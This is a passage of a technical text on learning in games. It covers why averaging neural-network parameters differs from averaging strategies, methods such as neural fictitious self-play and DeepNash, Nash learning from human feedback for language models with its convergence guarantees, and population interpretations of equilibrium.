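$$\sigma\big(v_1\max(0,w_1s)+v_2\max(0,w_2s)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

| Network | $w_1,\,w_2$ | $v_1,\,v_2$ | Bets with a high card | Bets with a low card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, −1 | 4, −4 | 98% | 2% |
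| Second | −1, 1 | −4, 4 | 98% | 2% |
| Average of the parameters | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 50% | 50% |

The second network is the first with its hidden units swapped, so the two behave identically, and their average behaviour is also the same. But if we average their parameters instead, the resulting network's behaviour doesn't depend on the card.

One solution is to train another network to imitate the average. Heinrich and Silver (2016) did this for fictitious play, in which each player learns a best response to the opponent's average past behaviour, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*. Each agent uses one network to learn the best response and a second to copy its own past best responses. The second network trains on examples from a fixed-size memory, which every past decision is equally likely to be in.

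This method also gives the right weights in games with several moves. In the earlier example of a player who continues and then goes left or right, if the agent has used both strategies equally often, 91% of the stored second moves go left, which is the share the correct average requires. But the memory has to cover the whole history. In Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards, learning diverged when Heinrich and Silver stored only recent behaviour.

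Learning the average takes extra time. *Monte Carlo Neural Fictitious Self-Play* (2019) reports that in matching pennies, ordinary fictitious play converged in 200 iterations and the neural version in more than 3,000. Researchers still use the approach. For example, *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) also trains a separate network on stored examples to approximate the average strategy.

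DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program, avoids averaging strategies. Its training method penalises each player for departing from a reference strategy (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022, *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*). The players learn until they reach the equilibrium of this modified game, which then becomes the new reference. In the paper's matching pennies example, both players start by playing heads with probability 0.999, and the first stage ends with these probabilities at 0.896 and 0.263. This reduces the gap from 2.00 to 1.27. Solving the equilibrium equations for the next two stages gives gaps of 0.28 and 0.05.

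The convergence proof assumes exact payoffs and continuous time, whereas DeepNash estimates payoffs from sampled games and stores its strategy in a neural network. The proof therefore does not guarantee that DeepNash's training run converged. Computing a best response is intractable in Stratego, so the evidence comes from play, including 42 wins in 50 ranked matches against people. Ataraxos also relies on regularisation, which its developers reduce together with the size of the updates as training proceeds.

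But the last iterate is not always the best choice. Straka and colleagues found that a moving average of the parameters, $\bar\theta_t=\tau\bar\theta_{t-1}+(1-\tau)\theta_t$, consistently played better than the latest network. This does not contradict the card example, because successive networks in one run differ only slightly and their hidden units usually keep the same roles. For example, if a single parameter $\theta$ gives a probability $\sigma(\theta)$, averaging the probabilities for $\theta=0.9$ and $\theta=1.1$ gives 0.7306, while averaging the parameters first gives 0.7311. Averaging the parameters of independent runs would be much riskier.

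### One language model for release

Developers often train language models on comparisons in which an annotator chooses the better of two responses. The usual method gives each response a score, which assumes that preferences do not form a cycle. But suppose one third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A.

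Nash learning from human feedback treats training on human preferences as a game in which two models each submit a response, and a model's payoff is the probability that annotators prefer its response. Suppose there are three possible responses, and annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 2/3. The equilibrium model gives each response a third of the time, and no rival can win more than half of its comparisons with that model. Now suppose that every training run ends with a model that always gives one response, and that A, B and C are equally likely to be that response. The expected strategy is at equilibrium, but the developer releases only one model, and a rival could beat it in two thirds of comparisons.

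Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, argue that averaging over training rounds is impractical here because developers would have to store and run every past model. Developers could run just one stored model for each response, drawn from the full set, but they would still have to store them all. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, favours last-iterate convergence because the equilibrium interpretation then applies to the final model.

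Recent methods differ in whether their guarantees cover the final model and whether they allow for random feedback. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) analyses optimistic multiplicative weights with exact preference probabilities. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) allows for sampled comparisons. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) has a guarantee for the average over rounds. Several of these methods penalise departures from a reference model, and "regularised" in the table refers to the game with this penalty.

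| Source | Model covered | Feedback | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Final | Exact | The gap in the original game shrinks exponentially after an initial phase, if some equilibrium uses every response |
| Zhou and colleagues | Final | Exact | The gap in the regularised game shrinks exponentially |
| Zhou and colleagues | Final | Noisy | The expected gap in the regularised game shrinks to a level set by the noise |
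| Tiapkin and colleagues | Final | Sampled comparisons | The gap in the regularised game is small with high probability |
| *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* | Average over rounds | Exact | The gap is of order $T^{-1/2}$ |

The noise level in the result of Zhou and colleagues can be high. For $K$ responses and a penalty of weight $\beta$, noise with variance $\sigma^2$ adds

$$\frac{4\sigma^2\ln(3K)}{\beta}$$

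to their bound on the mean relative entropy from the final model to the regularised equilibrium. With three responses and $\beta=0.1$, reducing this term to 0.01 takes about 2,200 comparisons per response for each payoff estimate, and the method makes two such estimates per update. A smaller step size does not reduce the term. This is probably a limitation of the proof, because the penalty gives the game curvature, and smaller steps usually reduce the effect of noise in such games.

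Tiapkin and colleagues control the noise by using more comparisons in each update as training proceeds. With a single prompt and a separate parameter for each response, their method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to reach a gap of $\varepsilon$ in the regularised game. This rate is consistent with the lower bounds for uncoupled players because the developer controls both players and sees both responses, and the penalty stays fixed. For neural networks, the theorem also requires conditions on how the parameters affect behaviour, which may not hold in practice.

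In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) object that most analyses assume the preference game is known. They include Zhou's and Tiapkin's work in this group, although both allow for random feedback. More seriously, they object that a model may rarely produce the responses it most needs to learn about. They construct a game in which an existing method that samples only from its current model makes little progress. With $\beta=0.01$, their theorem implies that the method's gap is still above a fixed constant after 180 million samples in at least 99% of runs.

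Developers do not always release the last iterate. Zhou and colleagues trained each model for ten epochs and kept the two checkpoints that won most often against the reference model, which for their own method came from epochs 5 and 8. Choosing by results against one opponent is unreliable when preferences form cycles. In the same experiment, checkpoints from two other methods, MPO and Nash-MD, won 70% to 72% and about 73% of comparisons with the reference model, respectively. But the MPO checkpoints won 51% to 54% of their direct comparisons with the Nash-MD ones.

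### Populations and uninformed opponents

The expected strategy is the right quantity for predicting what a large population will do. In his 1950 doctoral thesis, John Nash proposed a "mass-action" interpretation of equilibrium, in which each role in the game has a large population of players and a mixed strategy describes the share of them who use each action. Individuals don't have to randomise. If half of the players in each role of matching pennies always show heads and the other half always show tails, the population is at equilibrium.

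With 10,000 independent pairs of learners, the share of row players who show heads at round $t$ is within 0.01 of $\mathbb E[p_t]$ with probability about 95% or more. So an expected-strategy guarantee applies to something an observer can measure, even if no individual's strategy converges.

Predicting payoffs is harder because it depends on who plays whom. Suppose 80% of the column players always show heads and the rest always show tails. Each row player shows the side that its partners have shown more often so far. The table gives the results after many rounds.

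| Matching | Row players who show heads | Row players' mean payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Same partner throughout | 80% | 1 |
| Same partner while learning, then one round with random partners | 80% | 0.36 |
| New random partner every round | Nearly all | About 0.6 |

With fixed partners, the expected strategies give the correct share of heads but the wrong mean payoff, because each row player has adapted to its own partner, making their strategies correlated. Randomly rematching players after they have learned removes this correlation, so the payoff in the second row follows from the expected strategies, as $(2\times0.8-1)^2=0.36$. But if players change partners while they are learning, nearly all row players learn to show heads, so the expected strategy from fixed pairs no longer predicts even the share of heads.

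A random member of the population who meets a newcomer once is as protected as a player who secretly draws a run, as long as the newcomer doesn't know the member's history. This protection can last indefinitely if players meet a new partner for every play and don't share records, but it can disappear after a few rounds with a fixed partner.
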